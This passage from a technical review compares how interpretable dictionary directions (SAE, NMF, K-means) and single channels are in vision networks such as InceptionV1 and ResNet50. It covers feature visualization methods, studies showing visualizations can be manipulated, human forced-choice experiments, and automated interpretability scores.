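Gorton also wrote a preliminary report on mixed5b, the last convolutional layer, *Interpretable features and circuits in InceptionV1's mixed5b* (2024). According to Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), the report found interpretable features in polysemantic channels and a circuit (a set of connected features) running from mixed5a to mixed5b. Neither Bozoukov nor Gorton's paper on symmetry cites an interpretability score from the report, so the report is best treated as a set of illustrations. In the appendix on branches, Gorton adds that a small fraction of mixed5b features are heavily concentrated in the 5×5 branch, while most are more spread out.

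Bozoukov's own study covers the layers in between, mixed4a to mixed4e. One of these contains channel 55, which responds to both cats and cars. Following Gorton's correction, Bozoukov trained each SAE on a whole layer, with 16 features per channel and about a billion activation vectors. The SAEs used TopK with k = 32, which removes the L1 constant that mattered so much for channel 359. But using TopK assumes that the same limit of 32 active features suits both a plain background and a crowded scene. Bozoukov also took the ten largest activation vectors from each image, so the training data was skewed toward strong activations even more than Gorton's.

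Bozoukov set out to learn what the branches specialize in. In mixed4b, the features in the 5×5 branch mostly respond to animals in certain poses or positions, such as facing left or standing on the right side of the picture. In mixed4d and mixed4e, they tend to be specific to a kind of animal. Bozoukov also traced a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c. The face feature in turn connects to features in mixed4d for dogs with fluffy white fur and for dog legs.

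These descriptions are Bozoukov's own interpretations of exemplars at various levels of activation and of synthetic images, which in these layers were often too abstract to interpret without the exemplars. The quantitative results concern branches; for example, the animal-face feature has about 40% of its total weight in the 5×5 branch. The study gives examples of interpretable features but does not measure interpretability. It also does not compare features with channels as Gorton did, so we don't learn what happened to channel 55. Bozoukov suggests using automated interpretation to extend the analysis from selected examples to the whole network.

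## What do feature visualizations of dictionary directions show?

Gorton and Bozoukov supplemented their exemplars with feature visualizations, synthetic images that an optimizer builds to activate a unit strongly. These images are meant to separate things that usually occur together in photographs. If a feature's exemplars all show dog faces, the feature might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes, and a synthetic image should contain only what activates it. In experiments with channels, however, synthetic images have helped people no more than photographs did, and sometimes less. No study appears to have measured whether they are clearer for dictionary features.

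### What the optimizer maximizes

The optimizer starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a score. For channel k, the usual score is the channel's average over all positions:

S_channel(I) = (1/P) Σₚ xₚₖ(I)

where I is the image, P the number of positions and xₚₖ(I) the value of channel k at position p. For a dictionary feature, we can replace the channel with the feature's direction dᵢ and maximize the dot product with the whole activation vector xₚ(I):

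S_dot(I) = (1/P) Σₚ dᵢ · xₚ(I)

Alternatively, we can maximize the activity that the encoder calculates for the feature:

S_enc(I) = (1/P) Σₚ fᵢ(xₚ(I))

If dᵢ has only one non-zero weight, S_dot is just the channel score. S_enc can lead to a different image, especially when directions overlap. In the two-channel layer, the grille direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the encoder rule from earlier was ReLU(2.5 × channel 1 + 2.5 × channel 2 − 2.5). One position then contributes the following to each score:

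| Pattern at the position | Dot product | Encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grille at strength 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Snout at strength 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Grille at strength 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Snout at strength 3 | 2.4 | 5 |

At strength 1, a snout in a spare corner of the image raises the dot-product score almost as much as a grille, but doesn't raise the encoder score. An image optimized for the dot product might therefore show snouts among the grilles, and we could wrongly conclude that the feature is polysemantic. The encoder prevents this only at ordinary strengths, because its threshold is fixed and an optimizer that pushes activations far above their usual range will exceed it.

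The encoder score can also be hard to optimize. Its ReLU has zero gradient wherever the feature is off, so an optimizer that starts from random noise may be unable to make progress. Maximizing the value before the ReLU avoids this.

The choice matters more for some SAEs than for others. The baseline SAE in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) has separate encoder and decoder matrices, so the encoder can learn to reduce a neighboring direction's influence. Bozoukov tied the two matrices, which makes the encoder's value before the TopK step equal to the dot product plus a constant. The two scores then rank images the same way wherever the feature is among the 32 most active.

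Another possible score is cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation vector. The blog post *playing with vision embeddings* uses it for SAE features of a vision transformer. In the two-channel layer, adding a snout to a grille raises the dot product from 1 to 1.8 but lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.95, so cosine similarity favors the image with only the grille. Gorton and Bozoukov both cite the standard method for channels but don't specify which score they used for features.

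### How regularizers shape the image

Maximizing the score alone tends to produce noise, because networks respond strongly to fine patterns that mean nothing to people. Most methods therefore maximize S(I) − λR(I), where R penalizes unnatural images, or restrict the search in other ways. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reviews these methods. Penalizing differences between neighboring pixels, or blurring the image at each step, removes noise but also real edges. Optimizing inside an image generator gives realistic pictures, but we can't tell which parts come from the generator and which from the network under study.

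Most of the studies in this section use the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, which describes the image by its Fourier spectrum (as a sum of waves from coarse to fine) and boosts the coarse waves. It also shifts, rotates and rescales the image during optimization, so that only patterns robust to small changes remain. The method worked well on InceptionV1 but often failed on deeper networks, where fine-grained noise returned.

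Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave. Each wave in a Fourier spectrum has a magnitude r, its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets r to the average over a set of natural images and optimizes only the phases:

I = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})

where F⁻¹ turns the spectrum back into pixels. The reasoning is that people recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO needs no penalty constant λ and only two random changes during optimization, cropping and added noise.

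MACO gives every image the same mix of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph, whatever the unit responds to, so some of the natural look comes from the method. Fel and colleagues found that, in a vision transformer, removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the activation that the optimizer reached but made the images less natural. They also point out that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the network well, and that showing a network's reliance on a misleading cue may require an unnatural image.

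### Do synthetic images help people?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels of InceptionV1 with a forced-choice task. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little or negatively. They then had to choose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the channel score above, or photographs from ImageNet.

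In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance (50%) with no reference images. Their correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. In a second experiment, 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, judged 80 other channels. The gap was larger, with 72% accuracy for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople.

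Photographs may have an unfair advantage here because the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are meant to help people understand how a network handles natural images. This is a good reason to prefer photographs in practice, but synthetic images may still be better at isolating the part of an image that matters.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch in a different place. In one copy, the patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to eyes rather than faces should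 do well at this.

Fifty online participants saw each type of reference image. Participants were right 60% of the time without reference images, about 67% with synthetic images, and 66–67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Always picking the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%. The two lead researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. Synthetic images thus helped a little, but they lacked the advantage over photographs that was supposed to justify them.

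Both experiments tested only channels, with one visualization method and one network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the comparison to other networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* and found photographs more helpful than synthetic images in every model they tested. One was a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. This training made its synthetic images clearer than those of an ordinary ResNet50.

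Better regularizers can make feature visualizations more helpful. Fel and colleagues had 174 people do a version of the patch task for VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Participants did significantly better with MACO images than with no visualizations, while the older method gave no significant benefit. But Fel and colleagues tested output units, which stand for whole classes such as broccoli or obelisk, and didn't compare the visualizations with photographs.

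### When the image and the behavior come apart

People may struggle with synthetic images partly because a unit can respond to them differently than to photographs. In an extreme case, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a unit's synthetic images are unrelated to how it responds to photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues first added a small circuit to InceptionV1. Its output unit receives signals from the network's feather and donut units. A separate classifier, trained to tell photographs from synthetic images, shuts off the donut signal for photographs and the feather signal for synthetic images. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but an optimizer that tries to activate it produces a donut. When they did this for the whole last layer, every class had the visualization of a different class, and accuracy on ImageNet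 fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other method needs no classifier. They gave each channel in a layer of ResNet50 an extra term that stays at zero unless the channel is more active than it ever is on photographs. Synthetic images push channels that far, and the extra term then steers the optimizer toward an image the researchers chose. All 512 channels in the layer ended up with nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

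Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1, since nobody is likely to have tampered with the networks in this literature. They made a synthetic image for each class, ran it through the network and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs of the class. In the first two thirds of the layers, these activations differed about as much as those of photographs from different classes, and they became more similar only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat also has different textures from a photograph of one, but the mismatch extended into layers that respond to parts of objects. The test covered only output units and the older visualization method.

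Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on what we can infer from the images that activate a unit most and least. Even if we know both images and the unit's activation on each, there is always another unit that shares them but behaves very differently on other images. In the worst case, we can't even predict whether the unit's activation on a new image will be closer to its maximum or its minimum. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for much simpler functions, such as convex ones.

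The proof shows only that synthetic images are not guaranteed to be informative. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study did far better with them than by guessing, so the units in a trained network are evidently not the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with dataset images.

### Does this carry over to dictionary directions?

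The proof should also apply to dictionary features, because an SAE feature's activity is a weighted sum of channels followed by a ReLU, which is the same kind of calculation that produces a channel in the next layer.

The ResNet50 manipulation should also work on dictionary directions, although Geirhos and colleagues didn't test this. The added terms are zero on photographs, so the activation vectors don't change, and a dictionary trained on them would be the same as before. But the terms would become nonzero during optimization. An NMF direction has no negative weights, so its dot product would increase with them, and the optimizer would move toward the same decoy image. The visualizations would then show something unrelated, even though the dictionary would be just as accurate on photographs.

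SAEs have two further weaknesses. Their encoders are trained on photographs, and nothing in that training makes them accurate on the much larger activations that an optimizer can produce. Some SAE directions may also be unreachable because they have negative weights, which is one reason Colin and colleagues prefer NMF. In the two-channel layer, a pure snout is the closest any image can come to the direction (0.8, −0.6), so the visualization of that direction would look like the first channel's, even though the directions differ.

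If synthetic images confuse people because many channels are polysemantic, images of cleaner units, such as dictionary features, should be easier to use. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, nine of the 45 channels were hand-picked for being interpretable. Participants did only slightly better on these than on the randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't significant. The sample is small, but the result suggests that choosing cleaner units may not be enough to make the images easier to use.

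The studies that show visualizations of dictionary features don't settle whether those features are more interpretable than channels. Gorton showed pairs of features and channels, but no one rated them. Bozoukov found that the images in mixed4a to mixed4e were usually consistent with the exemplars, but this is one person's impression. Fel and colleagues used MACO to visualize the NMF directions of a ResNet50 and published the results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes next to matching crops of photographs, but they didn't include the visualizations in their experiment. When Colin and colleagues compared NMF features with channels, they showed participants only photographs. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a study of vision transformers, participants saw a MACO image of each SAE feature together with nine photographs and heatmaps. No group saw channels, and the study didn't test what the MACO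 image added.

### What a clean image is evidence for

A clean synthetic image is good evidence that at least one recognizable pattern strongly activates the unit, but much weaker evidence that the unit is monosemantic, because the optimizer needs to find only one way to raise the score. For a unit that responds to both cats and cars, the optimizer may produce a clean image of a cat alone. Generating several images that must differ from one another, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did for channel 55, is a better check, but it still covers only the strongest activations.

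A messy image is also ambiguous, because it may come from a polysemantic feature, a dot product that rewards neighboring directions, or a regularizer that doesn't suit the layer. A feature that looks cleaner than its nearest channel is therefore weak evidence for dictionaries, particularly if the researcher chose the pair. A stronger test would show people synthetic images of randomly chosen features and channels, made with the same regularizer and comparable scores, and measure how well the participants predict each unit's response to new photographs.

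## What do human experiments find?

People recognize the pattern behind a dictionary direction somewhat more reliably than the one behind a channel. In the main study, by Colin and colleagues, participants were right 4 to 9 percentage points more often for directions than for channels in ResNet50 and VGG16. The directions came from small NMF dictionaries, each covering only the images that one channel responds to most. No published experiment appears to have asked people to compare channels in a convolutional network with SAE features, such as those Gorton and Bozoukov trained.

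### The forced-choice task

The task is the one Borowski and colleagues used to compare photographs with synthetic images. A participant sees nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images, then picks which of two new photographs, the queries, belongs with the strongly activating ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants only which set of reference images fit a query better, so participants didn't have to name the pattern or know anything about neural networks. They could succeed with patterns they had no word for, such as a particular texture. They could also succeed without understanding the unit, for example by noticing that one query looked like the weakly activating images.

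The difficulty of the task depends on the images. Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set by a unit's activation and prepared 20 trials per unit. They used the 180 strongest photographs as references, splitting them into nine groups of 20 by activation and taking one from each group for every trial, so that all trials covered a similar range. They used the next 20 photographs as queries, and chose the weakly activating images in the same way from the other end of the ranking. The task is therefore about as easy as it can be, because participants have to tell one of the 200 strongest photographs from one of the 200 weakest.

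### Channels in nine networks

Zimmermann and colleagues gave this task to more than 1,900 crowd workers to find out whether larger and newer networks have more interpretable units. They tested seven convolutional networks, including InceptionV1 and ResNet50, and two vision transformers. For each network they drew a layer at random and then a unit within it, until they had 84 units. Drawing from all units at once would have favored the later layers of convolutional networks, which usually have more channels. Thirty people judged each unit.

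With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time in every network, and 83% of the time for ResNet50. Most differences between networks were not significant, even though the networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly lower than InceptionV1, the oldest. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that units were clearer in larger networks, which they had thought might have enough units to avoid superposition.

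The 80% score, which suggests that people understand most channels fairly well, depends on the extreme queries. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for ResNet50 and a version of it trained on images with captions, keeping the same references but taking the queries from less extreme points in each channel's range. Accuracy fell sharply when the strongly activating query came from the 99th percentile, which about 12,800 training photographs exceed. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Channels that people had found easy in the first version did not necessarily stay easy.

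The harder queries would be unfair if a channel responded to one pattern at the top of its range and another just below. Zimmermann and colleagues think this unlikely, because the activation distributions they plotted each had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. But a smooth distribution does not rule out polysemanticity. If snouts usually activate a channel at around 1.0 and grilles at around 0.8, with enough variation in each, the two can blend into one smooth curve. The drop in accuracy might therefore reflect a second pattern, or just fainter examples of the first.

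Scores also varied considerably among the channels of a single network. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to explain this variation by whether a channel's activity is concentrated at one place in the image and by how rarely the channel is active, but neither property predicted the scores well. SAE training rewards sparsity, so if rarely active channels are no easier to recognize than others, sparsity alone may not make dictionary features easier to recognize either. However, SAE features are usually much sparser than channels, so the result might not extend to them.

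### Pairing each channel with a direction

Colin and colleagues adapted the task to compare channels with NMF directions. An early version of their study, *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), covered only ResNet50, and the March 2026 version added VGG16. For each network, the researchers chose 80 channels and paired each with one direction. Most of the ResNet50 channels were ones Zimmermann and colleagues had tested, spread over 43 layers. Where the original channel could have negative values, which NMF does not allow, Colin and colleagues substituted the corresponding channel from the following batch normalization step.

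The early version describes how they found the direction for each channel:

1. Rank ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs by the channel's activation, and keep the 2,500 strongest and the 400 weakest.
2. Apply NMF to the layer's activations for the 300 strongest photographs, with k = 10 directions.
3. Choose the direction that is most often the most active of the ten across those 300 photographs.
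4. Rank the 2,900 photographs from the first step again, this time by their activation along the chosen direction.

The strongly activating references for each unit were nine photographs drawn at random from the top 150, and the weakly activating ones were nine from the bottom 20. Each unit had ten different trials. Each participant saw either only channels or only directions, so the comparison is between two groups of people.

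Suppose the 300 strongest images for the first channel in the two-channel layer contain 200 snouts and 100 grilles. People who see the channel's references see a mixture of the two. If NMF finds one direction for snouts and another for grilles, step 3 picks the snout direction. The other group then sees mostly snouts and should find the task easier. The experiment leaves out the grille direction, although the channel also responds to grilles.

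Each network thus had 80 separate dictionaries, none of which had to represent a whole layer. An SAE trained on a layer has to cover everything the layer encodes, including patterns that people find hard to recognize, and a random sample of its features would include some of those. Here, each channel was compared with the most common pattern among its own strongest images. The results can show that a clearer direction often exists close to a channel, but not that a dictionary replacing all of a layer's channels would be clearer on average.

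In an appendix to the 2026 version, Colin and colleagues defend choosing directions by frequency. They set k to ten because they expected each channel to mix fewer than ten patterns and the spare directions to absorb noise. A random choice could therefore pick a noise direction, which would be unfair to dictionaries. Choosing the direction that matters most to the network's prediction would be unfair to channels, since the researchers hadn't chosen channels that way. They consider frequency the least biased rule, although it might still inflate the gap because the channels went through no comparable selection.

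The researchers also illustrated each direction only with photographs from the 2,900 they had selected using its channel. A photograph outside that set never appears, even if it activates the direction more strongly than any other. The exemplars therefore differ somewhat from those a researcher would find by searching the whole dataset.

### Accuracy for directions and channels

The 2026 version reports three experiments. In the second, the weakly activating images came from the same or similar categories as the strongly activating ones:

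| Experiment | Directions | Channels | Gap (points) | Fewer errors with directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 | 22% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 | 37% |
| VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 | 19% |

Participants did better with directions than with channels in every comparison. But they were right more than three quarters of the time with channels, so they could use channels for most of what they could do with directions.

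Raw accuracy makes the gap look smaller than it is, because guesses succeed half the time. If people recognize the pattern in a fraction r of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is r + (1 − r)/2. Solving for r gives 67% for directions and 58% for channels in the first experiment, and 70% and 52% with matched categories. These figures assume that guesses are right only half the time, which may be too low. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports 60% accuracy on ResNet50 with references that carried almost no information.

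The first ResNet50 result is statistically weaker than it looks. The 95% confidence intervals (about ±1.5 points) don't overlap, but they describe averages across participants. Whether the result would hold for other channels also depends on how much the 80 pairs differ from one another, so the 2024 version used a regression that treats both the people and the units as samples from larger populations. In that regression, the 4.7-point gap is only just significant (p = 0.04), while the 8.9-point gap is clearly significant (p < 0.001).

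Zimmermann and colleagues measured 83.0% for ResNet50 channels, and Colin and colleagues later measured 78.8% for largely the same ones. Colin and colleagues treat this as a successful replication, since the two sets of channels were not identical. But the 4.2-point difference between the laboratories is almost as large as the gap between directions and channels, so people in the earlier study did about as well with channels as people in the later one did with directions.

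The choice of photographs may be part of the explanation. The references in the later study came from the top 150 of 50,000 photographs, a much less extreme selection than the top 180 of 1.28 million, and Zimmermann and colleagues had shown that less extreme queries make the task harder. Both groups in the later study faced the same procedure, so the choice of photographs doesn't explain the advantage of directions, but it suggests that the advantage is about as large as the effect of an ordinary change in method.

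Before their main experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues decided that a difference of 10 points between two networks would be large enough to matter in practice. All three gaps are smaller than that. However, the threshold came from a pilot study of networks, and nobody has set a threshold for choosing between channels and directions.

### Contrast images from the same category

In some trials, participants can choose the right answer without working out what the channel detects. Colin and colleagues show one in which it is hard to say what the strongly activating references have in common, but the weakly activating references make it obvious that the channel does not detect monkeys. A participant can therefore rule out the query with the monkey. Such shortcuts should be most common in deep layers, where channels tend to respond to some categories and not at all to others.

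To block the shortcut, Colin and colleagues looked at the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating images in each trial, then searched the 400 weakest images for ten with the same mix of labels. If they couldn't find ten, they replaced the labels with broader ones from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, so that a photograph of one dog breed could match a photograph of another. They repeated this up to three times and had to exclude only one unit completely.

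The gap between directions and channels widened from 4.7 to 8.9 points when the categories were matched. It should have narrowed if people did better with directions only because the categories were easier to tell apart. Accuracy for channels fell by 2.6 points, with a drastic drop in the last of ResNet50's four blocks of layers, where we would expect people to have relied on the shortcut most. Accuracy for directions rose by 1.6 points, which is harder to explain, since matching should make a trial more difficult if it changes anything. The rise may be chance, because different people took part in the two experiments.

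The widening may also be partly chance. The 2024 version pooled the two experiments and found that the gap did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.13). A second analysis, of how closely the categories in each trial matched, gave no evidence that the gap depended on matching. The control was also incomplete, because many trials could be matched only with broad labels. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that some shortcuts remained. The experiment is good evidence that directions keep their advantage under a partial control for category, but weak evidence that the control increases it.

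### The advantage grows with depth

In both networks, the advantage of directions was larger in deeper layers. The 2024 version gives the regression behind this for ResNet50. Its coefficients describe how the log-odds of a correct answer change from one layer to the next:

| ResNet50 experiment (2024 version) | Directions | Channels minus directions | Channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmatched categories | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
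| Matched categories | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Photographs and synthetic images | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The last column is the sum of the other two, assuming that the paper's coefficient for depth refers to directions, as the labels in its regression suggest. If so, channels are about equally easy to recognize at any depth, while directions get easier toward the output. The finding for channels fits that of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found no substantial relation between a layer's position and the scores of its channels in most networks. The exceptions were the two networks trained on images with captions, where position strongly predicted the scores.

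One possible reason is that deeper layers encode whole objects and their parts, which people recognize easily, but spread them over several channels. NMF can recover such an object as a single direction. It helps less in early layers, where many channels already respond to a single edge or color. If this is right, the size of the gap in any experiment will depend on which layers the researchers sample, and an average over 43 layers obscures a large difference between the first and the last.

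The pattern also makes it harder to connect the human results with the SAE studies of InceptionV1. Gorton's published comparisons of features with channels come from the first five layers, and directions had the smallest advantage in the early layers of ResNet50. An experiment on those InceptionV1 layers might find only a small difference, even if Gorton's individual examples are accurate.

### Axis alignment and the order of the networks

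Colin and colleagues also asked whether the two networks differ in how closely their dictionary directions line up with channels. One way to express the alignment of a non-negative direction d is the cosine of its angle to the nearest channel:

a(d) = maxₖ dₖ / ‖d‖

In the two-channel layer, this value is 1 for the snout direction, which coincides with a channel, and 0.8 for the grille direction. For a direction spread evenly over 512 channels, it is about 0.04. Colin and colleagues report alignment scores of 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so the directions in ResNet50 are somewhat further from single channels than those in VGG16.

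The further a network's patterns are from its channels, the more a test of channels will underestimate how easy the patterns are to recognize. Colin and colleagues argue that this happened with ResNet50, which was more interpretable than VGG16 only when people judged directions. The accuracies show this reversal if we use the ResNet50 experiment with matched categories. In that comparison, people were slightly more accurate on VGG16's channels than on ResNet50's (77.1% against 76.2%) but less accurate on its directions (81.5% against 85.1%).

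The evidence for a true reversal is weak. VGG16 leads on channels by 0.9 points, which is less than the uncertainty in the ResNet50 figure alone. If we use the first ResNet50 experiment instead, ResNet50 is ahead on both channels (78.8%) and directions (83.5%), so the order doesn't change. It is safer to conclude that the two networks are hard to distinguish on channels and that ResNet50 may have an advantage on directions.

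It is also unclear why the alignment differs. According to the published abstract, ResNet50's lower score is consistent with representations that are more distributed and "potentially more superposed". However, patterns can also lie between the channels without superposition, and we cannot determine which is the case from dictionaries of only ten directions in layers with far more channels. Batch normalization, which lowered the number of concept detectors in AlexNet, could also contribute, since ResNet50 uses it and the original VGG16 does not. These explanations are hard to separate with only two networks and a difference of 0.05.

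### Whether the network relies on the directions

In the 2024 version, Colin and colleagues removed each unit in turn to see how much the network relies on it, and measured how far the score for the image's class fell:

Δy = y − y′

Here y is the original class score (before the network converts its scores into probabilities) and y′ is the score after setting the unit's activity to zero. Colin and colleagues averaged this drop over the 300 images that activate the unit most. The drop was significantly larger for directions than for channels everywhere except in the first block of ResNet50, and the difference grew with depth. They concluded that the network relies more on directions, and presented this as one of the paper's three main findings.

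The 2026 version no longer supports that conclusion for ResNet50. It measures how sensitive the class score is to each unit and finds no significant difference between directions and channels. The abstract no longer lists the greater contribution of directions among the results.

The removal test may have favored directions, because removing a direction can delete more of the activation vector than removing a channel. In the two-channel layer, a photograph of a grille at strength 1 has the activation vector (0.8, 0.6). Setting the first channel to zero leaves (0, 0.6), so later layers still receive part of the signal, while removing the grille direction leaves (0, 0). The class score will therefore often fall further when the direction is removed, even if the network makes no special use of it.

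In 2024, Colin and colleagues argued that a good basis for interpretation should be both easier for people to understand and more important to the network. After this change, the evidence for ResNet50 gives reason to expect clearer images from directions than from channels, but it does not show that directions matter more to the network's decisions than the channels they came from.

### Other changes since 2024

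The main accuracies for ResNet50 are the same in both versions, so the revision did not weaken the central comparison. In the 2024 version, the third experiment also tested ResNet50, but participants saw synthetic images together with the photographs. They were right 80.0% of the time for directions and 74.1% for channels. Both figures are lower than those from the two experiments that used only photographs, so there was no sign that the synthetic images helped, though different people took part. The 2026 version replaces this experiment with one on VGG16, which extends the study beyond a single network.

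The response totals reported in the 2024 and 2026 versions, 15,720 and 16,835, seem to count different groups of people. The 2024 total equals 40 responses for each of the 393 participants who passed the quality checks. The 2026 total equals 35 for each of the 481 people recruited, but only 392 of them entered the analysis, and 35 responses from each of those 392 would total 13,720. The accuracies are therefore probably based on somewhat fewer responses than the 16,835 reported, though still many for a study of this kind.

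Colin and colleagues also changed their description of what the task measures between the two versions. In 2024 they wrote that it captures only "a loose proxy of interpretability", noting that a person can group images correctly without being able to explain why they belong together, and that learning a complex visual pattern usually takes repeated practice with feedback. In 2026 they defined interpretability for their purposes as visual coherence, which is what the task measures. The earlier caution still applies because the data are the same.

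### Human tests with other kinds of dictionary

A study of AlexNet suggests that directions found without a sparse dictionary can be more interpretable than channels. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared the network's neurons with the principal components of its activations, which are perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation as possible. In a user study, people found the components more interpretable than the neurons.

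This is surprising, since Collins and colleagues considered principal components hard to read, and random rotations of AlexNet's channels did worse than the channels themselves. Unlike random directions, principal components follow the structure of the data, which may be enough to make them recognizable. If so, some of the advantage that Colin and colleagues found might come simply from fitting directions to the data, rather than from NMF's non-negative, fairly sparse codes. Testing this would require showing people channels, principal components and NMF directions from the same layers, which neither study did.

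The closest human comparison of SAE features with single neurons comes from language models. In a study by Bricken and colleagues, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons from a small language model for interpretability, using examples from across each one's whole range of activation. The SAE features scored substantially higher. The examples included weak activations, which Colin and colleagues did not test, but the study relied on that one researcher's ratings, and results may differ for images.

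The human experiments on SAE features in vision used transformers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* trained SAEs on six vision transformers and replaced the forced choice with two other tasks. In the first, participants studied a feature's explanation and clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click scored 50 at a place with average activation and 100 at the place with the strongest activation. The median score ranged from 71 to 86 across the six networks, so people could usually locate the features. In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words, and their descriptions tended to fit better for networks whose features were easier to locate.

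The study had no group that saw single neurons. It also tested a favorable sample of features, choosing those that mattered most to the prediction for a given photograph and excluding any that were active on more than 10% of image patches. The study's most useful result for the comparison with channels is that participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, but located them less accurately than the features of any other network. People can therefore feel that they understand a feature when they don't. The published examples of SAE features in InceptionV1 rely on this kind of impression, so they need a test that can show when the observer is wrong.

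## What do automated scores find?

Human experiments are too expensive to cover many units. Zimmermann and colleagues spent at least $12,000 comparing nine networks and tested 767 units, about as many as the features in Gorton's dictionary for one branch of one layer. Several groups have therefore tried to calculate how interpretable a unit is, usually from how similar the images that activate it are.

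Dictionary features get higher automated scores than single units, sometimes by a wide margin. But only one published comparison appears to involve a convolutional classifier, and its score matches human judgments only moderately well. A later score matches them much better, but no published study appears to have applied it to dictionary features. Most of the remaining evidence comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together instead of applying filters at every position.

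### The Interpretability Index

Klindt and colleagues score a direction u by how similar its five strongest exemplars are:

II(u) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ), with M = 5

Here x₁ to x₅ are the exemplars, and the sum runs over all pairs of them. Dividing by M instead of by the number of pairs multiplies every score by the same constant, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

The result depends on the measure of similarity. The main measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), runs both images through a separate network, AlexNet, and compares their activations. LPIPS is a distance, so the scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better. Klindt and colleagues also tried two simpler measures, which compare the images' average colors and whether they have the same class label.

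The average similarity over pairs of exemplars cannot distinguish a unit that mixes two clear patterns from one with a single vague pattern. Suppose a channel's five exemplars are three snouts and two grilles, with a similarity of 1 between images of the same thing and 0 otherwise. Four of the ten pairs match, so the average is 0.4. A channel whose exemplars all resemble one another slightly, with a similarity of 0.4 for every pair, gets the same score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) therefore measures separately how clear the common theme of a unit's exemplars is and whether they contain several distinct themes. Its user studies checked both measures against human perception.

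To test whether LPIPS matches human judgments of images, Klindt and colleagues replayed the forced-choice trials from the human experiment on nine networks. For each trial, a simple program chose the query that was most similar under LPIPS to any of the nine strongly activating references. They measured how well the program predicted the participants' choices using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For the first two of ResNet50's four blocks of layers, the AUC reached 0.71. Agreement was lower in the later blocks, and InceptionV1 showed a similar pattern.

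An AUC of 0.71 is well above chance but leaves much of human judgment unexplained. It also measures how well LPIPS predicts single choices, not how well the index ranks units. Because agreement was poor in later layers, Klindt and colleagues compared directions and channels only in an early layer. Their comparison therefore does not cover the deep layers, where Colin and colleagues found the largest advantage for directions with human participants.

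### K-means directions, SAE features and channels

The comparison used layer 1 (256 channels) of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. The human data came from full-size ImageNet photographs, so even the moderate agreement with people might not hold for CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide.

Klindt and colleagues first averaged each channel over all positions, which left one activation vector per image. They then ran K-means on these vectors and used the center of each group as a direction. K-means sorts vectors into K groups and repeatedly moves the centers to bring them as close as possible to the vectors in their groups. It resembles a dictionary in which only one feature can be active at a time, as under the TopK rule with k = 1.

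The K-means directions scored higher than the channels, and the number of directions (128, 256 or 512) made no visible difference. They also scored higher than directions from principal component analysis, independent component analysis and NMF. When Klindt and colleagues split the channels into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half and ran K-means on each, the directions scored higher than the channels in both.

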